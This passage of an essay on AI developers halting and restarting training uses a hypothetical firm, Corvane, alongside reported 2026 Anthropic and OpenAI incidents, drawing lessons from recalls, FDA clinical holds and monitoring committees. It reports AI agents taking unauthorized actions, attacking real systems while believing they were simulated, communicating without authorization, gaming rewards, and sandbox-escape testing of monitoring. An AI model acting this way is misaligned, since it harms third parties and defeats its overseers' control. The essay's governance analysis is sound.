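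OpenAI recalled the model first, gave a partial explanation the next day, and accepted more of the fault after examining its own decisions. If it had waited until it could explain everything, people would have spent several more days using a model that might endorse their worst ideas. The recall was unusually easy because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version. A developer that lets people download its models cannot take them back.

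### What Anthropic said in the summer of 2026

Anthropic had more trouble keeping its account consistent. On 14 August it published the risk report in which it argued that no pause was necessary if its safeguards were followed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" and was not slowing development broadly.

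On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring software. In *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Mills and Sabin (2026) contrasted the pauses with the company's earlier argument.

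Anthropic had already mentioned the halt to evaluations on 30 July. The training pause is more awkward because, if it had lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, it was almost certainly under way when the risk report came out.

Anthropic has a literal defence, since it was talking about pausing its most capable models and had paused only some of the environments in which it trained them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also notes that the August report covered the period up to 15 July, before the search of the test records began. But the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating, so the cut-off date did not exclude all later events from the discussion. Anthropic's argument may have been accurate, but it left people with the wrong impression. The company could have avoided this by adding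 a sentence on 14 August to say that it had paused some higher-risk training while it improved its monitoring.

The company's explanation changed over the month as well.

| | 30 July | 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Closer to an operational failure than to misalignment | A failure of operational security, together with two alignment problems |
| Fault | A misunderstanding with a contractor, which Anthropic would fix as if it alone were responsible | Anthropic's security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies |
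| Scope of the halt | All cybersecurity evaluations | Those evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks |

The two alignment problems were motivated reasoning and recklessness. Claude had interpreted evidence that it was on the real internet in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation, and it was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

In July, Anthropic invoked a "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering practice in which staff reconstruct a failure without punishing individuals, hoping that people will then say what happened. It promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". As with Opus 4, the company could act before settling the underlying question.

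But the July post took a position on fault. It ended by listing four ways Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had found its incidents through its own review, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, the failure was more one of operations than of alignment, and its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew the third of these claims, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It also weakened the claim about the newest model. When researchers reran that model from points in the incident, it kept attacking in most runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic did not need to correct the account of what it had stopped on 23 July.

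Anthropic explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose. That is a fair excuse for a preliminary diagnosis, and publishing nothing until September would have deserved more criticism. But Anthropic could have published the action and the facts in July and held back the comparison with OpenAI. A company that says early on that it is less to blame than a rival will find it harder to change its mind later, because a correction would also help the rival.

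### What the notice should contain

A better first notice from Corvane might have read:

> On 3 March, Corvane stopped training its newest model because the model completed 23 of 50 simulated break-ins. Our rules require a halt at 20. We do not yet know whether the model is dangerous or the test was faulty. Our released products and other research continue. In January we said that this model was unlikely to reach 20, and nobody should now rely on that statement. An outside examiner will report on the cause by 31 March, including any mistakes we made, whether or not training has resumed by then.

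Every sentence of the notice would still have been true after the engineer found the file. The notice gives the score and the rule, so readers can see that Corvane followed its own procedure. It mentions from the start that the test may be faulty, so the later admission is less of a surprise. It also openly withdraws the January statement instead of leaving it for a reporter to find.

The sentence about what continues protects the company from having its halt exaggerated. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, though the company had described pausing only the higher-risk environments. A reader of that article could easily picture a much larger halt. Anthropic stated the scope, but in the middle of a long post about security. Neither that post nor Nolan's article gives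 the share of training that the paused environments made up, and a percentage would have been more informative than "higher-risk".

If its model has already harmed someone, a company should also privately tell the people affected before it publishes, and give them enough detail to protect themselves. Anthropic notified its contractor and contacted the three organizations on 27 July, three days before its post.

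Some halts will be too small for a notice. Anthropic's August post also describes a freeze in April, when the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. In February, it had discarded three days of training because a model was learning to game its rewards. If a developer had to issue a press release each time, its engineers would discard fewer bad days of training. The developer could instead list such halts every few months, which would give outsiders some idea of how common they are.

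### When nobody is to blame

No-fault wording can also hide real fault. If Corvane writes that "a configuration issue affected the evaluation", readers will not learn that somebody left the answers on the machines, or that a manager had turned down a request for a second person to check them. The same sentence could describe an unlucky accident or negligence. A company that finds such wording convenient once will probably use it again.

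Casar listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered in its reply to an earlier letter, including whether anybody at the company or its contractor had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. These were reasonable questions. According to the letter, OpenAI's report on its own incident acknowledged that a team had seen its models communicating without authorization in late May and that nobody had escalated it. An account of only the technical flaw would have omitted the failure to escalate, which may be more important to fix.

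Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later the company disclosed a fourth, from January 2026. Its first search had missed a set of test records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR's independent review, before the review had formally begun. Without that review, Anthropic would have had much less reason to reopen a search it had already announced as finished.

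A company can describe a failure precisely without naming the person responsible. In its August post, Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Nobody outside the company knows who the reviewers were, but other developers don't need their names to check whether their own reviewers make the same mistake.

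The protection should therefore cover honest mistakes by individuals but not concealment, much as Fast Track does not excuse a late report. At Corvane, the engineer who left the file on the machines could describe what happened without fear for her job. A manager who knew about the file and did not correct the first notice would not be protected. The company would also have to publish the cause by the date it promised. If 31 March passes without a report, people should assume that "we do not yet know" was an evasion.

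A firm deadline can rush an investigator into repeating Anthropic's July mistake. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and allows an extension if both sides agree. Corvane's examiner could publish what she has established by the deadline and list what remains open. The company's lawyers will object to all of this because a candid report may be usable in court even when the halt is not. A legislature could extend Rule 407's protection to such reports, but injured people would then lose some of the best evidence of what happened to them.

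### Halting together

If the penalty for pausing first makes every developer wait, they could agree in advance to pause together. Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed an early version of this in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the others would pause related work once they were told. Everyone would resume only after suitable precautions were in place. Developers might do this voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or under a law. Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as a particular obstacle, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

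Under such a scheme, rivals could not profit from a halt the way Firestone's competitors did from its recall. Raising the alarm would also be less of an admission of fault, because every member would stop.

But a joint halt makes a false alarm more expensive. If five developers each lose $4 million a day, a two-week halt costs $280 million instead of $56 million. If the danger is confined to Corvane's model and would do $5.6 billion of damage, the probability needed to justify a halt rises from 1% to 5%. Corvane should still stop alone at 1%. A joint halt makes sense below 5% only if the other four models may have the same problem. They might if all five companies trained their models in similar ways, but a stray file on Corvane's machines would be a poor reason to halt all five.

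By July 2026, a coordinated slowdown had much wider support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no developer could realistically hold back alone under "intense competitive pressure". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and Nolan reports that both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

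Within weeks, both companies had paused some work without any such framework. Competitive pressure evidently leaves room for halts that last a few weeks and cover part of a company's training, though it may well rule out longer ones. The danger is that a developer will cite the lack of an agreement as a reason not to make even the small halts it could manage.

The motives behind such calls are also open to question. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. Days earlier, according to an analysis from Fudan University, it had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Outside observers connected the two. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and also know that it gives up nothing until the others agree. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the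 industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Developers could start with a cheaper promise, which is to check their own systems whenever another member reports a serious problem. If each check costs $2 million, the other four members would spend $8 million in total, compared with $224 million for two weeks of halts. Anthropic did roughly this on its own initiative in July and had identified three incidents by the day after it started looking. Under an agreement, every other member would have had to start the same search that week, and they could all have published their results on the same day so that nobody had to go first.

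## Deciding who may restart and on what conditions

In its notice, Corvane explained why it had halted training and promised an account of the cause by 31 March, but it did not state the conditions for resuming. These are easy to leave out because nobody knows on the first day what will need fixing. The omission becomes awkward by the third week, when the people who called the halt have to decide for themselves whether they have done enough while a customer asks about June.

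OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its work several times in 2026, and it seems to have worked out many of its restart conditions during the halts. These episodes are a useful record of how a developer sets such conditions under pressure.

### OpenAI's restarts in 2026

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July and halted its cybersecurity evaluations, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The next day it connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face. It also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes first.

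The company worked out stricter security requirements over the following weeks, so the workloads that restarted first may have met a lower standard than the later ones. That is forgivable in an emergency, provided somebody goes back to check the early workloads.

That summer OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened their training environments and extended its monitoring. The pause became public on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer-facing products had continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI wanted to train at a smaller scale first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough or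 who would decide.

According to OpenAI's November account, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after its monitors detected a research model with limited internet access. An Associated Press story published at the time, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, placed the decision on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Readers could easily have assumed that this behaviour prompted the halt. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* puts the research model's incident on 2 September, probably a slip for the 20th. With three dates reported, an outsider can't easily tell how quickly OpenAI stopped.

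| Halt | What stopped | Condition for restarting | What came back first | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 19 July | Cybersecurity evaluations, and research runs with code execution or internet-capable tools | Clearance of each workload under new controls | A limited way of executing code | OpenAI described the halt on 18 August |
| Two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | A purpose (safer environments, wider monitoring) but no test | Smaller-scale training | 18 August |
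| Largest planned run | One very large reinforcement learning run | More evidence of good behavior and working safeguards | Smaller runs, by design | 18 August, with the run still on hold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | The halt by 27 September, the restart on 23 October |

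In the August statement, OpenAI describes each decision as something "we" did and names no person or committee, so a reader cannot tell whether the people who called a halt also ended it.

In September OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. That condition depends on the company's own confidence, so outsiders could not show that OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI also said it expected to "hit pause" again, which should make later halts look less like reversals.

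During the halt, OpenAI published its proposal to require safety documents before any further frontier reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules. It restarted three days later. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes tests and repairs before the restart but no such document. OpenAI had presented its guidelines as early ones, so this does not quite contradict them. But it had just published the standard it thought should apply, and it would have been natural to say whether its own restart met it.

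The tests seem to have been serious. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, the agents found no simple way to reach the internet without being detected by monitoring, and OpenAI made continuous security testing one of its criteria for authorizing new training. So after the next halt, the company should have at least one restart condition written in advance.

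OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For the 22 days before that, anyone relying on the September statement, including a rival deciding whether to pause as well, would have thought that training was still halted. OpenAI may have had a good reason to hold back the details, since its tests had uncovered a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and an early description could have helped attackers. But it could have published one line on 1 October saying that training had resumed.

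Outsiders had not confirmed all of the company's repairs either. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said that earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified this.

### Restarting by the clock

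American stock exchanges end most market-wide halts automatically, under rules known as circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes and then resumes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the market reopened automatically each time. No official had to declare that prices were now correct, so nobody's reputation depended on the restart.

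A timed restart works for a trading halt because the halt is meant to give traders time to think, and a further limit protects the market if they are still panicking when it reopens. An AI developer could also use a timed restart, for example to let staff catch up on a backlog of alerts. But it would be a poor way to end a halt over a dangerous model, because the model will be just as dangerous in two weeks if nobody has changed anything.

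Limits can also be too close together. In January 2016, China's exchanges introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. On two of the first four days, traders returned from the pause eager to sell before the second limit, and the market closed within minutes. The regulator then suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows in a model that such a rule can make prices more likely to reach the level that triggers it. A research team whose model's score is nearing 20 has a similar reason to rush its riskiest experiments before the halt.

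An expiry clause leaves more room for judgement, because the halt ends on a set date unless somebody renews it with reasons. Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei could extend in January, worked roughly this way. The clause makes it harder for an official to prolong a halt to protect her reputation, because she has to put her name to each extension and explain it.

The explanation should include what the company will do with the time, because a longer halt only postpones the danger if nobody learns or fixes anything. Suppose that after two weeks Corvane's head of safety puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 3%. Another two weeks would cost $56 million and allow a test that a dangerous model fails 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. On average the test would prevent:

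0.03 × 0.8 × $5.6 billion ≈ $134 million

She should renew the halt. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.7%. A second test of the same kind would prevent only about $31 million of damage on average, so she should let the halt expire. (The calculation leaves out the cost of dealing with harmless models that fail.)

If a halt ends automatically on its expiry date, anyone who wants to restart needs only to wait, and a tired safety team may let the date pass without acting. That is tolerable for a small halt, such as a pause in one closely monitored training environment. If the danger could be severe, a named person should have to decide on the expiry date whether to restart, and the halt should stay in force until that person decides.

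### A listed fault and a deadline for the answer

In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if the agency does not object. But once the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay a trial or suspend one already under way, the company needs the agency's explicit permission to proceed.

Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the matter by discussion with the company. To impose a hold, it tells the company which studies must stop and briefly why, by telephone if necessary, and it must send a written explanation within 30 days. Once the company has responded to every problem listed, the FDA has 30 calendar days to reply in writing, lifting the hold or giving reasons for keeping it. If the agency misses that deadline, the company must still wait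 for the answer. A hold can be partial, so that patients already taking a drug continue while no new ones join.

Under this procedure, the company has to address a list of faults but doesn't have to confess to anything. This is easier to do in public than admitting incompetence. The official who keeps a hold in place has to give reasons, so she can't prolong it without explanation to avoid blame. She can still delay by calling the company's response incomplete, because the 30 days start only when a complete one arrives.

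Holds also combine conditions written in advance with conditions written during the halt. Federal rules set out the general grounds for a hold in advance, such as an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or too little information to judge the risk. The FDA writes the specific conditions after it has seen the problem. An AI developer could do the same. Corvane's framework might require that after any halt, somebody explain the result, remove its cause, and have a second team repeat the test. During the March halt, the company would add a requirement that the team rebuild the test machines and search them for other stray files.

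People write better general restart rules before a halt because they don't yet know which answer will suit them. After the halt, they know enough to write better specific rules, but they also know which customer is waiting for a restart. If OpenAI had published even a general rule before July, it could have used that rule to explain each restart, and readers could have compared what it did in August and October.

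### Restarting in stages

A developer can also restart work in stages. In August, OpenAI cleared research workloads individually, moved safety and alignment work into the stricter environments first, and left its largest run until later. By November, it required a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release.

A small restart can provide evidence that is unavailable while the system is halted. It is also easier to undo, because stopping again four days after restarting a tenth of the work is a minor setback compared with having to explain the reversal of an announced full return.

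Putting safety work first makes sense because researchers cannot study or repair a model's behavior without running it, but it also tempts other teams to describe their experiments as safety research. While running at a tenth of its normal scale, Corvane would still lose $3.6 million a day, or about $25 million over a week, so its finance director will want to know what each stage is for.

A more serious difficulty is that a small run may not reveal what a large one will do. OpenAI says AI safety cases cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation, partly because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. If that is right, smaller runs can show that the monitoring works and that staff respond to alerts, but they provide limited evidence about the largest run. Its first days will still be partly an experiment, and the company should staff them accordingly.

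### Giving the decision to someone else

Someone has to judge whether the company has met the conditions for restarting. Corvane's head of safety called the halt and her team set up the faulty test that caused it, so her reputation is at stake in both. Staw, who ran the original escalation experiment on students, later looked for the same problem in banks, where managers may keep bad loans on the books as if the borrowers will pay.

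*Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. After senior managers left, their banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. A change of outside directors had no such effect. The managers who approved the loans were apparently slower to give up on them than their successors were.

In *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, Weisbach (1995) found a similar pattern in companies that had bought other businesses. Around a change of chief executive, companies became more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. This also held when the old chief executive had retired, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because boards fired one person over the acquisition and hired another to sell it.

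Neither study establishes that newcomers make better decisions. A new manager may write off loans that were worth keeping, because she can blame her predecessor for losses declared in her first year and her later results will look better. Similarly, a new head of safety might lift a sound halt to show that her predecessor was timid, or extend a needless one to show that he was careless. Neither Staw and colleagues nor Weisbach could randomly assign managers to organizations. Random assignment is possible in the laboratory, but there the replication of Staw's student experiment found only a modest effect.

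*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) provides better evidence about cause, because it studies a bank that scheduled its loan officers to move to new borrowers after about three years. As the date approached, officers' reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Admitting that a loan was going badly hurt an officer's career less than having a successor discover it. Expecting a handover was therefore enough to make officers more honest.

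We can estimate the same incentive for Corvane's head of safety, who found the file herself in the earlier example. Confessing would lower other people's belief in her competence from 0.5 to 0.2. Suppose that belief would fall to 0.05 if a second person found the file and learned that she had hidden it. She then does better by confessing once the chance of discovery exceeds 0.3/0.45, or two-thirds, even if she cares nothing for the company's losses. Without a second reviewer, that chance might be close to zero. Scheduling a review by somebody else on day 14 of every halt could change her behavior on day 2.

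The date for bringing in a second person has to be set in advance. If the company appoints one only when it already suspects the first, the appointment amounts to an accusation, and managers will avoid making it.

### Committees that see the results first

Many large drug trials have long handled this problem with an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. During the trial, the committee sees how patients on the drug are doing compared with the other patients. The company and the treating doctors normally do not see this comparison, so that early results can't influence them. The committee works from a charter written before the results arrive. At set points it recommends that the company continue, change, pause or stop the trial. The company makes the final decision, but it would have to explain itself if it ignored a warning.

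The charter usually limits how the committee may act on repeated checks of the data. If a committee checks the results for a useless drug five times, and announces an effect as soon as a result is significant at the usual 5% level, it will be wrong about 14% of the time. Statisticians therefore require very strong evidence at the early checks and come close to the 5% standard only at the last one.

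An AI developer needs the same discipline when it retests a model. On the test from the renewal example, a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing once, but a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. If Corvane may retest until the model passes, a pass is weak evidence of safety. A failure followed by a pass should raise the head of safety's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 3% to about 5%. The restart condition should therefore fix the number of tests and count the failures. Corvane could throw out its score of 23 only because it could show that the file had spoiled the test.

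AstraZeneca, for example, paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide in September 2020, after a participant in Britain fell ill, so that independent committees and regulators could review the data. British trials resumed after six days. The FDA did not let the American trial resume until 23 October, more than six weeks after the pause. Both sets of reviewers concluded that the trials could resume, and AstraZeneca did not have to vouch for its own vaccine in either country.

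The American committee showed its independence again the following March. AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective, and the committee objected that the figure might rest on outdated data. It told a government health institute, which made the objection public, and within days the company published a slightly lower, updated figure of 76%. The objection was much harder to ignore because the committee could take it to someone other than the company.

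### What an AI developer could copy

AI developers cannot adopt the whole arrangement. A drug trial has a comparison group and a countable outcome, and its committee may meet only a few times a year. Corvane's evidence changes every day, and people will disagree about how to interpret 11 break-ins out of 50. The useful parts are the charter, the separation from the schedule, and the outside channel for objections.

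OpenAI already has bodies that could take on some of these decisions. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. According to EconoTimes, the advisory group also handles disagreements over whether to disclose an incident. The company's governance framework of May 2026 has a chapter on who is responsible for managing risk. It covers critical incidents under the headings of detection, investigation and response, and external reporting. There is no separate heading for restarting, though resuming work may come under "response".

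Under this arrangement, the chief executive can both call a halt and end it. The board is the obvious body to approve a restart, since its outside directors do not run the training schedule. The bank study gives a small reason for caution, since a change of outside directors made no difference to write-offs. This may be because such directors depend on managers for information. A board committee approving a restart would need to hear directly from the testers, including any who disagree.

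In November 2026, OpenAI brought in four outside groups that might supply that information. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, under protocols that cover a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. In September, Transluce had said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed at the time.

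Safeguard assessors could fairly easily inform the separate decision of when training may resume. Before a restart, they could state in writing whether the company had met each condition, and the company could publish their findings alongside its own. The chief executive could still restart against their advice, but she would be overruling named experts in public, which most chief executives would want to avoid.

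Corvane could do this on a smaller scale. The head of safety would write the list of faults in the first week, the engineers would respond to it, and a research director from another project would decide within five working days of receiving a complete response. The engineer who wanted a third run could send her objection straight to the outside examiner.

### What it costs to bring in a second judge

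A newcomer knows less than the person she replaces. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, found that when a loan officer went on leave, that officer's borrowers were less likely to get new loans and more likely to miss payments. These effects were smaller when the bank could expect the absence, as with maternity leave. A developer should therefore hand over only the decision. Corvane's head of safety would stay on the investigation and explain the evidence, while somebody else decided what to do about it.

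Outside review also takes time. If it adds five days to each halt, it costs Corvane $20 million per halt and pays for itself by preventing one disastrous restart in about 280 halts. Assessors already on the premises can follow the repairs as they happen and may add only a day or two, which is a strong reason to appoint them before a halt instead of during one.

Being on the premises may also make assessors less independent, because they will eat lunch with the staff, rely on them for access and perhaps hope to work there. Assessors who work elsewhere can face pressure too. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the result before it was published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post. A company does need to remove details that would help an attacker, but its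 security staff should do this, since communications staff have other concerns. METR still took part in the critical review published in October, so the company has not silenced it. A better agreement would let the company delete only security details and let the assessors say how much it had deleted.

The hardest problem is that a restart condition can prove wrong once people understand what happened. After the July incident, a developer might reasonably have promised to restart as soon as it had built stronger isolated environments. OpenAI later concluded that such environments could not by themselves contain highly capable models. A developer that kept that promise would have restarted with too little protection.

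One remedy is to derive the restart conditions from the incident as the investigation proceeds. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model, designed to work on its own for long periods, after it misbehaved. The company turned the failures it had seen into tests and found that when the model did better on them, it also behaved more safely in later use. This is encouraging, but tests built from old failures will miss new kinds, so passing them should be only one of the conditions.

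Conditions can also be too strict. Suppose that on 3 March Corvane had promised not to resume until it had retrained the model to be worse at hacking. After the engineer found the file, the company would still have been committed to spending weeks fixing a fault that the model may not have had. Corvane would have needed to change the condition, and everyone waiting for the model would have wanted it loosened.

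The company can tighten a condition with only the head of safety's approval, since nobody is likely to tighten one to please a customer. To loosen a condition, it should need the agreement of someone who is not responsible for the schedule, and it should publish the old and new conditions side by side with the reason for the change. If the repeat score were 11, Corvane could cite the file as its reason and would probably get that agreement in a day. If the score were 24, the only reason it could give would be the date in June.

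## Issuing and lifting a regulator's stop order

Under all the arrangements so far, someone at the company still decides when to restart. A regulator can take over that decision, and the customer who wants Corvane's model by June has little influence over a government official. But the official also has a reputation to protect, and the public sees only some of her mistakes. If she lets a dangerous model back on the market and it hurts people, they will know whom to blame, but the people who would have benefited from a harmless model she kept off the market for a year may never find out.

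### What officials get blamed for

Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about 15 years, complained in a 2010 book review that regulators delay or refuse new products to protect themselves (*Drug Kingpin*, Issues in Science and Technology). An official who approves a harmful drug can lose her career over it, he wrote, whereas keeping a useful drug from patients is "usually a nonevent".

Blame can shift an official's decision far from the cut-off for halting described earlier. If a missed hazard would be fifty times as bad as a needless stop, the official should stop the model when the chance of danger is above about 2%. But if she would get all the blame for a missed hazard and only a tenth of the blame for a needless stop, she would issue the order at 0.2% and keep it in force until the chance fell below that level.

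Miller was reviewing *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard. Carpenter argues that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of the main limits on it. Congress, doctors, patients and drug companies all judge the agency, some by whether its decisions turn out well and others by its scientific skill, procedures or compassion. An official who stops a product overnight may look vigilant to patients but lawless to the company's lawyers.

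Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models how such an agency decides when to approve a product. Because it guards its reputation for protecting the public, it treats approval as irreversible, or reversible only at a cost. It watches evidence of harm build up over time:

X(*t*) = μ*t* + σz(*t*)

Here X is the harm observed by time *t*, μ is the product's true rate of harm, and σz(*t*) is random noise. The agency can estimate μ by dividing X by *t*, but it has to wait four times as long to halve the uncertainty. It approves the product only when the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting for more evidence. It therefore waits longer than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would suggest.

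The same reasoning applies to lifting a stop order. Suppose a regulator has stopped Corvane's model, there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, and another week of testing would show whether it is. Keeping the order for that week costs $28 million. A dangerous model would do about $140 million of damage in a week on average, so lifting the order now has an expected cost of only $7 million. But if the model proves dangerous, the official who lifted the order will have to issue a second one. If she dreads that as much as a $500 million loss to the public, she will add $25 million to the expected cost of lifting the order. That brings the total to $32 million, so she will wait. Officials would have less reason to wait if the regulator treated repeated orders as routine.

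Officials can also be too slow to stop a product they once approved. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, points out that the FDA office with legal authority over drugs already on sale had also approved them. It had less reason than anyone to reopen those decisions. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, told the Senate in 2004 that the reviewing division regarded a drug as "its own child". Carpenter admits that reputation's effect on the office is difficult to prove, although similar complaints went back to 1963.

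He also notes that the FDA's powers over an approved drug were too blunt. Companies had promised 1,191 further studies of drugs already on sale, and by September 2004 they had not started 68% of them. The agency couldn't fine a company for failing to start a study or restrict its advertising. It could suspend approval of the drug, but that would have punished patients and their doctors too, so companies could safely ignore the threat. An AI regulator whose only serious power was to recall a model would have the same problem.

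### Errors nobody can count

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) adds that a regulator's mistakes depend partly on which products companies submit and when. In the paper's model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and it can run more tests, apply for approval or give up. Tests are cheaper for large companies. If a small company applies after little testing, the regulator suspects that it couldn't afford more tests. A large company's early application looks more credible, so the regulator approves more bad products from large companies. After long testing the pattern reverses, because the regulator wonders why a large company didn't apply sooner, while a small company that kept paying for tests seems to believe in its product.

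A developer under a stop order also chooses when to ask to restart. This gives the regulator another reason to count every test, including those the developer didn't submit, instead of relying on the developer's size or confidence.

Carpenter and Ting's evidence is mixed. Among large companies' drugs that took a long time to develop, those from the most experienced companies had fewer signs of mistaken approval, as the model predicts. The model predicts the opposite for drugs developed quickly. That pattern appeared in a sample of 18 drugs but was no longer statistically detectable when they widened the sample to 34.

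Carpenter and Ting studied only mistaken approvals, because mistaken refusals are hard to identify. Most drugs that other countries approve eventually reach the American market, and nobody can know which drugs every country wrongly refused. They cite an FDA epidemiologist's estimate that the painkiller Vioxx caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. They also cite a claim that the late arrival of one heart drug caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year, but warn that nobody had established this rigorously. A regulator that wants to learn from needless AI stops has to collect the evidence itself, for example by tracking what happens in countries where the model stayed available.

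### When the company complains louder

Fear of criticism can also make a regulator too lenient. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007, published in 2009) models an official who wants both to do a good job and to look competent. The company she regulates threatens to publicize her mistake if she is wrongly tough, and keeps quiet if she is wrongly generous. Able officials follow the evidence because they are usually right. Less able ones are sometimes generous whatever the evidence shows, so that nobody discovers their mistakes.

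Leaver tested this on 99 American electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. State commissions set the utilities' prices and could review them when costs fell, and a review would usually lower bills. An official who will soon need another job should worry more about her reputation. In the model, the weight she gives it relative to doing the job well is 1/[(1 + *i*)^(*T*+1) − 1], where *T* is the length of her term and *i* is the rate at which she discounts the future. At a rate of 5%, lengthening a term from five years to six lowers that weight from about 2.9 to 2.5.

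Leaver's estimates are consistent with this. An extra year in a term raised the chance of a price review by about 6 percentage points on average, with a 12-point increase for the utilities whose costs had fallen the most and no effect for those whose costs had risen the most. It was also associated with savings of about $20 a year for an average household. If longer terms mainly gave companies time to corrupt officials, they should have made reviews less likely.

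Leaver's data don't show whether the commission or the utility requested a review. Officials with longer terms may also have more experience, but she points out that reviews dropped soon after states shortened officials' terms, before the officials could have lost any experience. This suggests that experience isn't the explanation, though she did not follow individual officials.

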